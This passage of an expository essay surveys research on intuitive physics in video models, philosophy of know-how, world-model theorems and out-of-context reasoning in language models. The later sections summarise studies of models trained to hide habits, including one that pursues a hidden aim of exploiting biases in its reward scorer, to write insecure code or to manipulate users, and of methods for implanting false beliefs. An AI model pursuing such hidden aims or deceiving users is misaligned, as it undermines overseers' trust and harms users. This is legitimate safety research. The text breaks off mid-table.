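Both abilities did rely on some of the same attention parts in this region of the network, which combine information from nearby places and moments. When Joseph and colleagues suppressed this local processing, both abilities got worse, while the recognition of objects in still images hardly changed. Suppressing links between nearby moments reduced the accuracy of plausibility judgements from 78% to 52%, close to guessing, but probes could still read direction fairly well.

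A network can therefore detect that a ball has vanished without a single compact record of the ball's velocity that serves every purpose. This fits the earlier description of a network's competence as many local pieces. The evidence gives weaker support to the claim that direction plays no part in plausibility. The forecast of a chase depends on whether the string moves, but a network could store "moving" in one set of units and the forecast in another, with the first feeding into the second. The probes for direction also came from videos of one ball on a straight path, which are much simpler than a scene of a cat and a string in a living room.

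A physics engine that stores a ball's position and the edge of a table can compute the answer to a new question about them straight away. If a network instead has a separate pattern for each task, it may need training on the new question.

### The Flip Test

The most demanding recent test requires video models to generate the future instead of reacting to it. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models a single starting image and a short description that named the possible outcomes. For example, a box at the edge of a desk will either stay or fall. Each model then generated a video, and two Gemini models classified the outcome it showed without being given the starting image separately or the right answer.

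The images come in minimal pairs, which are nearly identical but have opposite outcomes. In one simulated pair, the centre of a 20-centimetre box is 2.9 centimetres inside the edge of the desk in one image and 2.9 centimetres past it in the other. The 300 pairs cover 25 tasks, such as balls and pipes, seesaws, dominoes and cups under a stream of water. Half of the pairs are simulated and the rest show real-world scenes, though most of the real-world images are edited photographs or synthetic stills.

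A model solves a pair only if both of its videos show the right outcome. Random guessing would solve 25%, and always choosing the same outcome would solve none. The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3% of the real-world pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones, an average of 18.3%. The other models averaged between 5.7% and 14.3%. Larger models, newer versions and training aimed at physics or robots made little difference.

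These models can score below 25%, the rate expected from coin flips, even if they have learned some physics. Where the judges could clearly read both videos, the models had shown the same outcome for both images in 72% of real-world pairs and 89% of simulated ones. They generated one likely future for the scene regardless of the detail that decided it. The scoring was also strict, counting unclear videos and disagreements between the judges as wrong.

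The control steps avoid this difficulty with the baseline. Luo and colleagues used four images in which the box moves outwards in three equal steps, and only the middle step takes it past the tipping point. A model that registers the box's position relative to the edge should change its answer at that step and not at the other two. The video models changed their answers about equally often at all three steps. The difference between the rates was at most 7 percentage points in either direction and was not clearly different from zero for any model.

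Gemini 3.6 Flash, which takes images and answers in text, did much better on the same images. It changed its answer on 61% of the deciding steps and 15% of the others. So the images contained the information, but the video models failed to use it.

The final part, the sweeps, placed the object at 30 positions on both sides of the tipping point. For the three video models tested in this part, the share of videos that showed the box falling, or the corresponding event in another task, barely changed across these positions. Even a box far over the edge was hardly more likely to fall, so the models' error was not just a misplaced tipping point. Two vision-language models predicted a fall more often as the box moved farther over the edge, although they tended to predict it before the box reached the tipping point.

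To find out where the video models go wrong, Luo and colleagues changed the description to state the correct outcome. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 then solved 73.7% of the pairs. It could usually draw a falling box once the text said the box would fall, so most of its earlier failures came from not working out which outcome to draw. Drawing was also a problem, since the model still failed on the other 26.3%.

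Gemini 4 Argon, a more capable model, solved 87.3% of the real-world pairs when it answered directly from the image, but it made many mistakes near the tipping point. When it could write programs to measure the image before answering, it solved 93.3% of the pairs and got all but three of the 480 sweep images right. Adding a physics engine changed its answer in only 4 of 761 scenes. Once the model had measured how far the box stuck out, the physics was simple. It could apply a general rule that fits in a sentence, such as that a box falls when its centre is past the edge.

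### Why the results conflict

V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys and the Flip Test's 18.3% come from different tasks. V-JEPA was given a video in which the ball had already vanished, and its error only had to be slightly higher for that video than for the other one. In the Flip Test, a generator has to produce the event itself and show it clearly. Similarly, a person may recognise a wrong note but be unable to sing the right one.

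The distinctions also differ in size, since a vanished ball changes a whole region of the picture, while the Flip Test often depends on a few millimetres. V-JEPA's summaries leave out details that are hard to predict, which could easily include the exact overhang of a box. V-JEPA predicts from several frames of motion, whereas the Flip Test supplies one still image.

Finally, the models differ, since Luo and colleagues tested generators and did not include V-JEPA. Some evidence suggests that generators contain more information about physics than their videos show. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained probes on the internal states of three video generators and found that they did about as well on IntPhys 2 as networks like V-JEPA 2. But those scores were only between about 55% and 68%, so this extra information may be slight. Results also depend on the type of probe. In *How Do Video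 Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), a probe that could compare moments in time scored 37 points higher on V-JEPA 2 than one that used a simple weighted sum.

These differences explain much of the conflict, but probably not all of it. In the experiment with the platform and the gap, V-JEPA 2 only had to react to a finished video, and a platform and a hole differ by far more than a few millimetres. It still got the platform wrong. In that test, as in the Flip Test and the solidity and collision tests that V-JEPA failed, the outcome depends on how two objects are related. The networks have learned from video that objects persist, keep their shape and follow smooth paths. There is much less evidence that they have learned when one object stops, supports or blocks another.

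"Cats chase string" describes a relation between a cat and a string. A video network could learn that cats, moving strings and leaping tend to appear together, yet still generate the same leap whether the string is just within the cat's reach or just beyond it.

### What interaction adds

Su and colleagues suggest that action might be what is missing. Many psychologists believe that children learn physics by pushing, dropping and stacking things. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this idea with towers of two to four coloured blocks. They used a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, not a video network.

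One copy of the model learned by trial and error. For each tower it was shown, it output how far to move a misplaced block, then received a reward based on where the block ended up and whether the tower was stable. Another copy learned from examples of the best moves. Both became almost perfect at sliding a misplaced top block back to the centre, with average rewards of about 20 out of 20.

Neither copy learned much that carried over. When the misplaced block lay on the floor beside the tower, the task was still to give a number that would bring it to the centre, but the distances were larger, and both copies scored slightly below zero. Training to judge whether a tower was stable did help with moving the top block, but it helped about equally under both methods. On photographs of real wooden towers, the copies trained to judge stability were right about 60% of the time, much less often than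 people.

Even before this training, probes could easily decode from the model's activations whether a tower was stable, but the model did not use this information reliably. The probe result is less impressive than it sounds, because in these simple images a few pixels may be enough to tell whether a tower is stable.

Trial and error had one possible advantage. When two copies of an older model learned two tasks in turn, the copy trained by trial and error could still do the first task, while the copy trained on examples soon lost that ability. Mixing the examples for the two tasks largely prevented this loss.

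The experiment is only a weak test of the idea about children, because a child who plays with blocks for months gets far more varied feedback than the model did. In the main version, the model received only a score and was never shown what its move did to the tower. Another version gave the model three images in a row, which showed the results of two earlier moves. The model learned that task too, but couldn't transfer what it had learned to the version with one image.

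Recordings of actions can still teach a network which results follow from which movements, as they did for V-JEPA 2's robot arm. Hristov and colleagues tested three other models that take an action as part of their input. Each model's prediction error rose when they gave it an action that didn't match what happened next. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that the error of one of these models, LeWorldModel, also rises when an object suddenly jumps to another place. But changing the colours in the video raised the models' errors too, even when the action was right and the objects moved exactly as before.

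## Why different representations can lead to the same action

A child who has only heard that cats chase string and a network trained only on video may both be useful for getting a cat out from under a sofa. The argument that explains this has two premises:

1. An agent's choice depends on what it expects each available action to lead to, and on how much it wants those outcomes.
2. Representations in different formats can produce the same expectations.

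It follows that two agents with the same goal can make the same choice even if they represent the facts in different formats.

### The decision at the sofa

Suppose that getting the cat out is worth 10 points. Calling the cat costs nothing and works with a chance of 0.3. Dangling a string costs 1 point, for the trouble of finding one, and works with some chance p. To get the expected value of each action, we multiply its chance of success by 10 and subtract its cost:

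calling: 10 × 0.3 = 3

string: 10p − 1

The string is the better choice whenever 10p − 1 is more than 3, which means for any p above 0.4.

The logistic unit in the earlier example gave a chase a probability of 0.80, which makes the string worth 7 if a cat that chases it also comes out. After hearing the sentence, the child who knew nothing about cats expected about 72% of them to chase string, which makes it worth 6.2 to her. A more trusting hearer might take the sentence to mean 0.9, which makes the string worth 8. All three forecasts favour the string even though they differ, so a weaker second premise would be enough for the argument. The forecasts only have to fall on the same side of 0.4.

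Now suppose the only string is in a locked trunk, and fetching it subtracts 5.2 points. The threshold rises to 0.82. Fetching the string is worth 2.8 points by the network's forecast and 3.8 by the trusting hearer's, while calling the cat is still worth 3. So the trusting hearer fetches the string, but a system that used the network's forecast would call the cat.

Such disagreements are fairly rare and usually do little harm. If fetching the string takes c points, the threshold is (3 + c)/10, so forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9 lead to different choices only when c is between 5 and 6. If the true chance is 0.8, the trusting hearer loses 0.2 points on average by fetching the string when c is 5.2, and could never lose more than 1 point on average on a decision of this kind. A vague sentence is therefore good enough for most decisions about cats and string, unless the stakes are much higher.

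The first premise doesn't hold for every agent. Suppose the goal is to keep the cat under the sofa until a visiting dog has left. An agent that expects string to bring the cat out will put the string away. A policy that only reproduces what people did in recordings might dangle it anyway, because it has no expectation about what the string will do. This doesn't undermine the argument, which requires only that shared expectations be sufficient for the same choice, not necessary. But we can't infer an expectation from seeing an agent dangle string.

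Whether two agents choose alike also depends on how finely we divide their options. The two children agree when choosing between calling and using the string, but they may disagree about whether to tug the string quickly and then pause or drag it slowly and steadily, because only one of them has seen which works better.

### Knowing how and knowing that

The child who grew up with cats knows how to move the string, and philosophers disagree about whether this is a kind of factual knowledge. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that it isn't. He was attacking the view that acting intelligently means first considering a relevant fact or rule and then acting on it. He pointed out that people can also consider a rule well or badly. A child might remember too late that cats chase string, after the cat has left, or try to apply the rule to a sleeping cat. If every intelligent act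 required an earlier intelligent act of considering a rule, that earlier act would require another one before it, and nobody could ever begin.

Ryle described a poor chess player who memorises every maxim a good player can think of and can recite them on demand, but still plays stupidly. He later concluded that knowing how to do something is a set of dispositions to do it well in varied circumstances.

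Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that Ryle's regress relies on two assumptions that are never true together. The first is that anyone who does something uses knowledge of how to do it, and the second is that using a fact always involves considering it. The first holds at most for intentional actions, since people digest food without using any knowledge of how to do it. The second is false because people use the fact that turning a knob opens a door whenever they walk through one, usually without thinking about it. If we call this automatic use "considering" too, then considering isn't an intentional action, so it needs no know-how of its own and the regress stops.

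According to Stanley and Williamson, to know how to get a cat out with string is to know, of some way of moving the string, that it is a way to get the cat out. The child who grew up with cats knows that *this*, the tug and the pause, is a way to do it, and she doesn't need words for it. Stanley and Williamson add that she must think of the movement under a "practical mode of presentation", because someone could watch a film of the tug, know that it is a way to get a cat out, and still be unable to do it.

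John Koethe argued that this account assumes what it should explain, because the practical mode of presentation is just know-how under another name. Carlotta Pavese later tried to supply the missing explanation by comparing practical ways of thinking to computer programs, which break a task down into steps that a particular machine can already perform. This answers Koethe only if those basic steps don't require know-how themselves.

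Yuri Cath's objection uses an example in which Charlie learns to change a light bulb from a book. The book's author filled it with false instructions, but a printing error happened to make the ones about light bulbs correct. Charlie seems to know how to change a bulb, but most philosophers would deny that he knows the corresponding fact, because his belief is true only by luck.

Others point to H.M., a patient who could form almost no new conscious memories after brain surgery. Over several days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he didn't remember doing it before. Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer reply that H.M. needed instructions every time, and that these gave him the facts he needed to start. This reply works only if the growing accuracy of his hand is not part of knowing how to trace the star, which is roughly what Ryle's followers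 would dispute.

Stanley and Williamson's claim is about the content of know-how, not its format, so the dispute has limited bearing on the argument about the sofa. Even if know-how is knowledge of facts, a network's weights or a child's trained movements could hold those facts without a stored sentence. Ryle's opponents can also accept one consequence of his regress. A stored sentence does nothing until some process retrieves it and combines it with a goal, and that process can't always be another stored sentence. Jerry Fodor, who believed in an inner language, argued in 1968 that the chain of instructions ends in elementary operations that the nervous system carries out directly. So even the child who heard the sentence relies on some process that doesn't need a stored sentence.

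Practice may extend this part of her mind. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) takes a theory of skill learning from the psychologists Fitts and Anderson. In this theory, a learner starts with explicit instructions, and repetition turns them into automatic routines of the form "if this, then do that".

### What many choices reveal

One decision about string tells an observer only that p is probably above 0.4. An agent that does well at many different tasks reveals much more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that under certain conditions an observer can calculate the probabilities that govern the agent's world from its choices alone. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

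- The world has a finite number of states. The chance of moving from one to another depends only on the current state and the action, and never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions.
- The agent sees the whole state, and always responds in the same way to the same history and goal.
- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as getting the cat out and then getting it back under the sofa, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
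- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − d times the best possible chance. The number d is its failure rate.

Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The observer's estimate of P is then wrong by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

If a string works with probability 0.8 and the agent's failure rate is 0.1, the estimate can be off by at most 0.20 at a depth of 10 and 0.085 at a depth of 50. A depth of 10 is therefore enough to settle the decision when the threshold is 0.4. When the threshold is 0.82, the error must be guaranteed to stay below 0.02, which requires a depth of about 890. These are worst cases, so the actual error may be much smaller.

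Deeper goals can make up for frequent failure. An agent that reaches only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but does so on goals of depth 500, still allows an estimate of P to within 0.08. Rare events are harder to estimate, because the error can be larger than the probability itself. If P is 0.01, then at a depth of 50 and a failure rate of 0.1 the error can reach 0.021, about twice P. Richens and colleagues conclude that a competent agent may never have learned about some unlikely events.

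### How the proof works

The proof gives the agent a series of bets. Suppose someone will dangle the string ten times, with the cat back under the sofa before each try. The agent must first raise its left or right hand. If it raises the left, it achieves its goal when the string works at most k times, and if it raises the right, when the string works more than k times. It can't influence how often the string works, so the best it can do is pick the more likely result.

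If the true chance is 0.8, the probability that the string works more than seven times in ten tries is 0.68, and the probability that it works more than eight times is 0.38. The best agent therefore raises its right hand for every k up to 7 and its left hand from 8 onwards. An observer who sees it switch at 8 can estimate the chance as 8 out of 10, or 0.8. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must switch at the same place, because the wrong hand would reduce its chance of success by far more than a tenth. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could also switch at 9, and the observer would then estimate 0.9. More tries make the estimate finer, but ten tries already count as a depth of 21, since each try means returning to the start and then getting a result.

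The theorem's assumptions are strong. It requires the chance to stay the same over time, but a real cat tires of string after a few tries, so the chance changes.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents broke the assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

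The result is very different for an agent whose goals must all come true immediately after its first action. Even if the agent achieves these goals perfectly, an observer can't put any useful bounds on the probabilities, because choosing the best single step requires knowing only which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is. Likewise, in the sofa decision, every p above 0.4 led to the same choice. We could learn more if actions lost points. If we slowly increased the points deducted for using the string, an agent that forecast 0.80 would switch to calling at 5 points, and we could work backwards to 0.80 if we knew its forecast for calling. The immediate goals in the theorem have no such deductions to vary.

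### Extensions of the theorem

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random, as long as its failure rate is below 0.5. At 0.5, it could toss a coin for every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing. Allowing random choices loosens the bound on the error. For a chance of 0.8, a failure rate of 0.1 and 50 tries, the largest possible error is about 0.10, compared with 0.06 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

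The theorem also holds if the agent can't see the whole state, even though an agent that sees nothing could hardly learn where the cat is. Cifuentes explains that the bets don't require the agent to find its way around, because it can move at random until the tries are complete and only has to know which result is more likely. But the goals still refer to the real state of the world. If they referred only to what the agent observes, and all states looked the same to it, the agent could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities, and the method would fail.

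Cifuentes also found simpler bets that are enough. An agent can choose between betting that the string fails on a single try and betting that it works r times in a row. If the true chance of the string working is 0.8, the probability is 0.20 for one failure, 0.21 for seven successes in a row, and 0.17 for eight. The best agent therefore bets on seven successes but not on eight, and an observer can infer from these two choices alone that the chance is between about 0.797 and 0.812.

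*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the requirement to do well on every goal with one to do well on average. It also notes a limit of the recovered model, which gives the chance that string will work but can't in general show whether a cat that came out for string would have come out for calling on that occasion. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) examines what an agent's memory must contain when the agent has to work out from its own experience which world it is in.

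The idea behind these results dates back at least to 1970, when Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator" theorem. People often cite it as showing that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues argue that it shows only that such a controller responds in a fixed way to each state. A controller that did the same thing in every state would also qualify, though nobody would call it a model.

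### Does the agent use the model?

A simple list could pass the betting test. The correct answers for ten tries are "right hand" for k from 0 to 7 and "left hand" for 8 to 10. A program that stored these eleven answers would place every bet correctly, and an observer could recover the 0.8, although the program never calculated anything with that number. Like the memorising network, the program would have a separate entry for each case. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the policy carries the information, but the format and use of that information remain open.

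Storage limits give good practical reason to doubt that very general agents work from lists. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no real system could store an answer to each. A network that succeeds at a wide range of deep goals absent from its training has to work out its answers from something they share. This argument is not part of the theorem, whose proof uses only a small set of goals that a list could easily cover.

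Researchers could tell a list from a single estimate by altering the suspected estimate inside a network and checking whether all the network's bets shift together. Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence risks being circular, because an agent that adapts properly to such changes must already have a causal model. But the reasoning is circular only if researchers assume that the agent adapts, and they can test this experimentally.

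An agent may also have a better model than its behaviour shows. If it plans badly, it will fail at many goals, and the theorem will guarantee little about what it has learned. A probe of its activations might still find that knowledge.

### Being told the odds and sampling them

The argument about the sofa assumes that an expectation of 0.8 has the same effect on a choice however the agent acquired it. Experiments on human choice have tested something close to this. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between two options with different payoffs. Half of them read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see sample payoffs, before making one choice for real money. These are four of the six problems, with 25 students in each group:

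| Option A | Option B | Chose A after reading the odds | Chose A after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 4 with chance 0.8 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| Win 32 with chance 0.1 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| Win 32 with chance 0.025 | Win 3 with chance 0.25 | 64% | 12% |
| Lose 3 for certain | Lose 32 with chance 0.1 | 64% | 28% |

Option A has the higher expected value in all six problems. Choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points between people who read the odds and people who sampled. Those who read the odds chose as if rare events mattered more than they should, as predicted by prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, while those who sampled chose as if rare events mattered too little. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

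Much of it comes from small samples. The typical student pressed the buttons 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button, and 18 of the 25 students who sampled the option with a 0.1 chance of winning 32 never saw it pay out. Across all the problems, 78% saw the rare event less often than its true odds predicted. Students also gave more weight to recent draws. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

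The child who learned about string from a few afternoons with cats has the same difficulty. If string works with a chance of 0.8 and she sees seven tries, there is a 58% chance that it works at least six times. If it does, and she treats the success rate she saw as the true chance, her estimate will be 0.86 or higher. She will then fetch the string for 5.2 points, although calling would have been slightly better.

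Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that sampling explains almost the whole gap. They reanalysed the original data, applying prospect theory to the frequencies each student had seen instead of the true odds. Most choices then fitted the theory, at about the same rate as the choices of students who had read the odds. They also repeated the sampling task with 46 students, whose estimates of the odds closely matched what they had seen, with a typical correlation of 0.97. If they are right, the two groups chose differently because they had different information, and the gap does not undermine the argument about the sofa.

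In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig later combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but a smaller gap remained when sampling error was close to zero. So people with nearly the same information still chose somewhat differently depending on how they had acquired it. The first premise needs a small correction for people, because the weight they give to an expectation can depend on its source.

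Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, cite two analyses based on the frequencies people saw. These found that people give too much weight to rare events both when they read the odds and when they sample, and, unexpectedly, more so when they sample. In the paper's own two experiments, some people read the odds of one option and sampled the other, and the difference in weighting disappeared. People may convert both options into a common form when they have to compare them. Someone at the sofa would face such a comparison if she had read about string but learned about calling from her own cat.

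### Language models that read odds or outcomes

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models and 360 people choices between risky options, presented either as stated odds or as lists of 20 or 100 past outcomes. The leading reasoning models of the time, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose the option with the higher expected value only modestly less often when they read outcomes instead of odds. The drop was much larger for conversational models such as GPT-4.1. People, by contrast, came closer to maximising expected value when they saw outcomes.

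Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same open models and traced the difference between the two types mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. One plausible explanation is that a reasoning model turns the list into odds by counting the outcomes before it chooses. But smaller open models with such training still showed large gaps, and the experiment used only three basic pairs of options. Both formats were also in the model's context, so the results don't show how a model would treat odds learned during training.

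Very different processes can produce similar overall choices. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), people and two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, chose between the same two options 100 times, with feedback after each choice. In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points, while the risky one gave 1 point nine times in ten and otherwise lost 10. The risky option loses points on average, but people chose it 71% of the time and the models between 74% and 90%, depending on the model and on how it received the history of earlier rounds.

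Judging by these totals, the models and people seem to neglect the rare loss in the same way, but the order of their choices differs. Between 81% and 98% of the models' choices matched a rule of picking whichever option had paid more in the previous round, compared with 67% of people's. After a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided the risky option for one round and then went back to it. People were most likely to choose it three rounds after the loss, then gradually became more wary, as if they thought another loss was due.

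## From examples to a statement, and from a statement to action

The child who grew up with cats can probably put the rule into words, and the child who heard the sentence can act on it. Language models use words and also learn from examples, so researchers can test both conversions on them. They train a model on examples and ask it to state the rule, or train it on the statement and test whether it acts accordingly. This is called out-of-context reasoning because the model has to draw its conclusion from training data that is not in its current input.

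### Naming a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained language models on examples and then asked the models to state the fact the examples implied. The examples referred to Paris only by an invented name, "City 50337". Each gave one distance or compass direction between City 50337 and a real city, for instance that it lies 16,900 km from Sydney.

One distance places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second usually narrows this to two points, and a third shows which is right. A model therefore has to combine several examples to identify the city. The researchers added random errors to the distances so models couldn't match them to figures they had read before. They also left out real cities within 2,000 km because those would have made the task too easy.

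The researchers trained ten copies of GPT-3.5 on five disguised cities, with about 5,000 examples for each. The models then had to say which city each name stood for, without first reasoning in writing. On average they named the right city 56% of the time. A model that had learned which five cities were involved, but not which name belonged to which, would have scored 20%. The models could also use what they had inferred. Asked to choose a typical food of the city from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57%.

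In another task, each example showed one flip of an invented coin. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time from one that lands heads 70% of the time. The models were often wrong when asked for the coin's bias, but the flips had weakly affected their answers. Models trained on the 80% coin gave "0.8" a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin did. The researchers could use this difference alone to identify which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4.

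A third task used 19 arithmetic functions with random names, and each example gave one input and its output. A model might sometimes answer "x + 14" regardless of its training, so the researchers also measured how often it gave this answer for the other functions. The models usually wrote correct definitions of simple functions, including x + 883 in a separate test, but had trouble with functions that both multiply and add. The researchers then removed the names and trained each model on a mixture of two functions. The models reproduced the mixture of outputs almost perfectly but did poorly, though better than chance, at picking the right pair of functions from a list.

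Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the examples into GPT-3.5's input instead of training on them. The model did worse on every task than it had with training, and it essentially failed on the cities and coins. This suggests that the trained models identified the cities during training. If they had done so by recalling examples when questioned, GPT-3.5 should have done at least as well with the examples in its input. The result doesn't show that training is generally the better way to learn from examples, because the researchers chose the tasks to suit training and did not let the model reason in writing.

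### What the training adds

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on such tasks and examined what changed inside it. They left the model's original parameters alone and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, which changes the output of one layer. Then they recorded what the adapter added at 20 points in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the additions lay along a single direction, so the adapter was doing much the same thing whatever the model was reading.

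The researchers then trained a single vector to add to the activations in place of the adapter. For the cities and functions, they added it only where the invented name appeared. This worked at least as well as the adapter. Their explanation is that the model already has an internal pattern for a city such as Tokyo, which it uses for all sorts of questions about Tokyo. Training finds a vector that pushes the activations for the invented name towards this pattern, and the model then applies what it has learned about Tokyo to the name.

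Wang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and some of their results complicate it. If training simply moved the invented name's activations to those of the real name, the vector should resemble the difference between the two. It usually didn't, and separate training runs on the same function produced quite different vectors. A model also may not have a ready-made pattern for a function like x + 883.

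If the hypothesis is right for the cities, the models connected the distances to a concept they could already talk about, rather than building a statement from the distances alone. A language model trained on records of how "Animal 731" reacts to string might identify it as a cat in the same way, but only because it had read a lot about cats. Fitting the examples isn't enough. When the researchers put adapters on every layer, the model could answer almost none of the questions about what the invented names stood for, probably because it fitted the training examples too closely.

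### Models that describe their own habits

Betley and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to test whether models can describe habits that they learned from examples. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of those experiments with smaller changes to the models. In one, a model learned to prefer gambles to a certain reward, for example an even chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. When asked questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety, it always gave answers that fitted the habit. A model trained to write insecure code described its code correctly 85% of the time. Models trained to trick a user into saying a particular word identified the word, or otherwise showed that they had it, in 66% of answers when the word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

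A very small adapter on one layer was enough for this, and a single vector reproduced nearly all of its effect. The vector for risk had almost nothing in common with the one for insecure code, and adding it to the insecure-code model produced accurate descriptions of the code only about 20% of the time. So the training didn't create a general ability to report on habits. A simpler explanation is that pushing a model towards the idea of risk makes it choose gambles and also makes it more likely to answer "risk". Wang and colleagues found some support for this in a model trained to play safe, where the words its vector most favoured included several like "cautious" and "lowering". The model's description was accurate because it had the same cause as the behaviour, and the model need not have examined its behaviour.

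Models are much worse at describing a trained habit when the question doesn't mention it. In *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained models to have a wide range of habits and asked them open questions, such as whether they had any unusual characteristics. The models described their habits less than 10% of the time, and larger models did no better. The researchers then trained one adapter across hundreds of models with known habits to make each model describe its own. When they added the adapter to models with other habits, the success rate rose to 38% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 77% for one with 14 billion.

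The adapter was better at reporting particular habits than the reason behind them. One model had learned dozens of habits that all served the hidden aim of exploiting biases in the program that scored its answers. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of 52 habits, up from two, but it never stated the aim.

Some of the reports are also false. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested such adapters on seven hidden habits. The adapters completely missed some of the habits and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Kutsyk and Zieliński's method, which also uses the data that produced the habit, detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of invented habits.

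### Acting on a description read in training

Research on the step from statement to action began slightly earlier. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". The training data contained no German replies by Pangolin. The researchers then asked the model, in English, how Pangolin would answer a question on another topic. The model succeeded only if it replied in German.

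After training on 300 copies of the same description for each chatbot, the model did the right task at most 6% of the time, which the researchers could not distinguish from the untrained model's 2%. With 300 different paraphrases, the score rose to 17%. Recalling the descriptions was easier than acting on them, and even the smallest models learned to recall them very well. Acting on a description was harder still when the question mentioned only the company behind a chatbot, so that the model had to combine two training documents, and the best score was 9%.

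A description can also make a model learn faster from experience. In another experiment by Berglund and colleagues, models received up to 1 point for a positive film review and 10 points for writing in German. The prompt didn't mention German. Models that had read descriptions of Pangolin soon discovered the larger reward, and after 500 training steps 88% of their reviews were in German. Models that hadn't read the descriptions never discovered that reward.

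Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) found a similar effect in *Out-of-Context Abduction* with an invented chatbot called Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They trained GPT-4o in rounds on replies with more and more such words. A copy that was first given the description of Axolotl reached 50% vowel-initial words after four rounds, while a copy without the description took seven.

The same researchers tested whether GPT-4o could match examples to a description it had read. They filled the conversation with German replies, presented as its own, and asked for its name. It answered "Pangolin", the chatbot described as replying in German, at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it saw no replies. But it failed the same test for two other described chatbots, and seeing replies full of vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed for all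 three.

### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

A model that acts on a description once may still ignore it the rest of the time. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, therefore developed three measures of what they call belief depth:

- Generality: does the model use the fact in tasks that involve it only indirectly?
- Robustness: does the model stick to the fact when it examines its own answer or someone challenges it?
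- Internal similarity: do the model's activations for the fact look like those for statements it learned as true in ordinary training?

Generality and robustness would be relevant on Schwitzgebel's account of belief, described earlier, because both concern what the model is disposed to do. Internal similarity matters more to philosophers who think beliefs are stored representations.

The researchers compared three ways of implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, mainly in Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The first was to state the fact in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions written by another model. The second was to edit the parameters directly with AlphaEdit, a successor to Meng and colleagues' fact-editing method. The third was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents that treat the fact as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with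 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One of the false facts was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test generality, the researchers asked the model to write the program for a smart oven to see which temperature it used. They asked what safety rules a commercial bakery needs, since a hotter oven calls for stricter ones. They also asked for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which requires reasoning that hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model judged whether each answer fitted 450°F or 350°F.

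To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that recommended 450°F, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. To test internal similarity, they trained probes to separate true statements from false ones on other subjects, then applied the probes to statements about the implanted facts.

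| Method | Generality | Robustness | Internal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Good | Poor | Good on ordinary probes |
| Direct editing | Poor | Poor | Poor |
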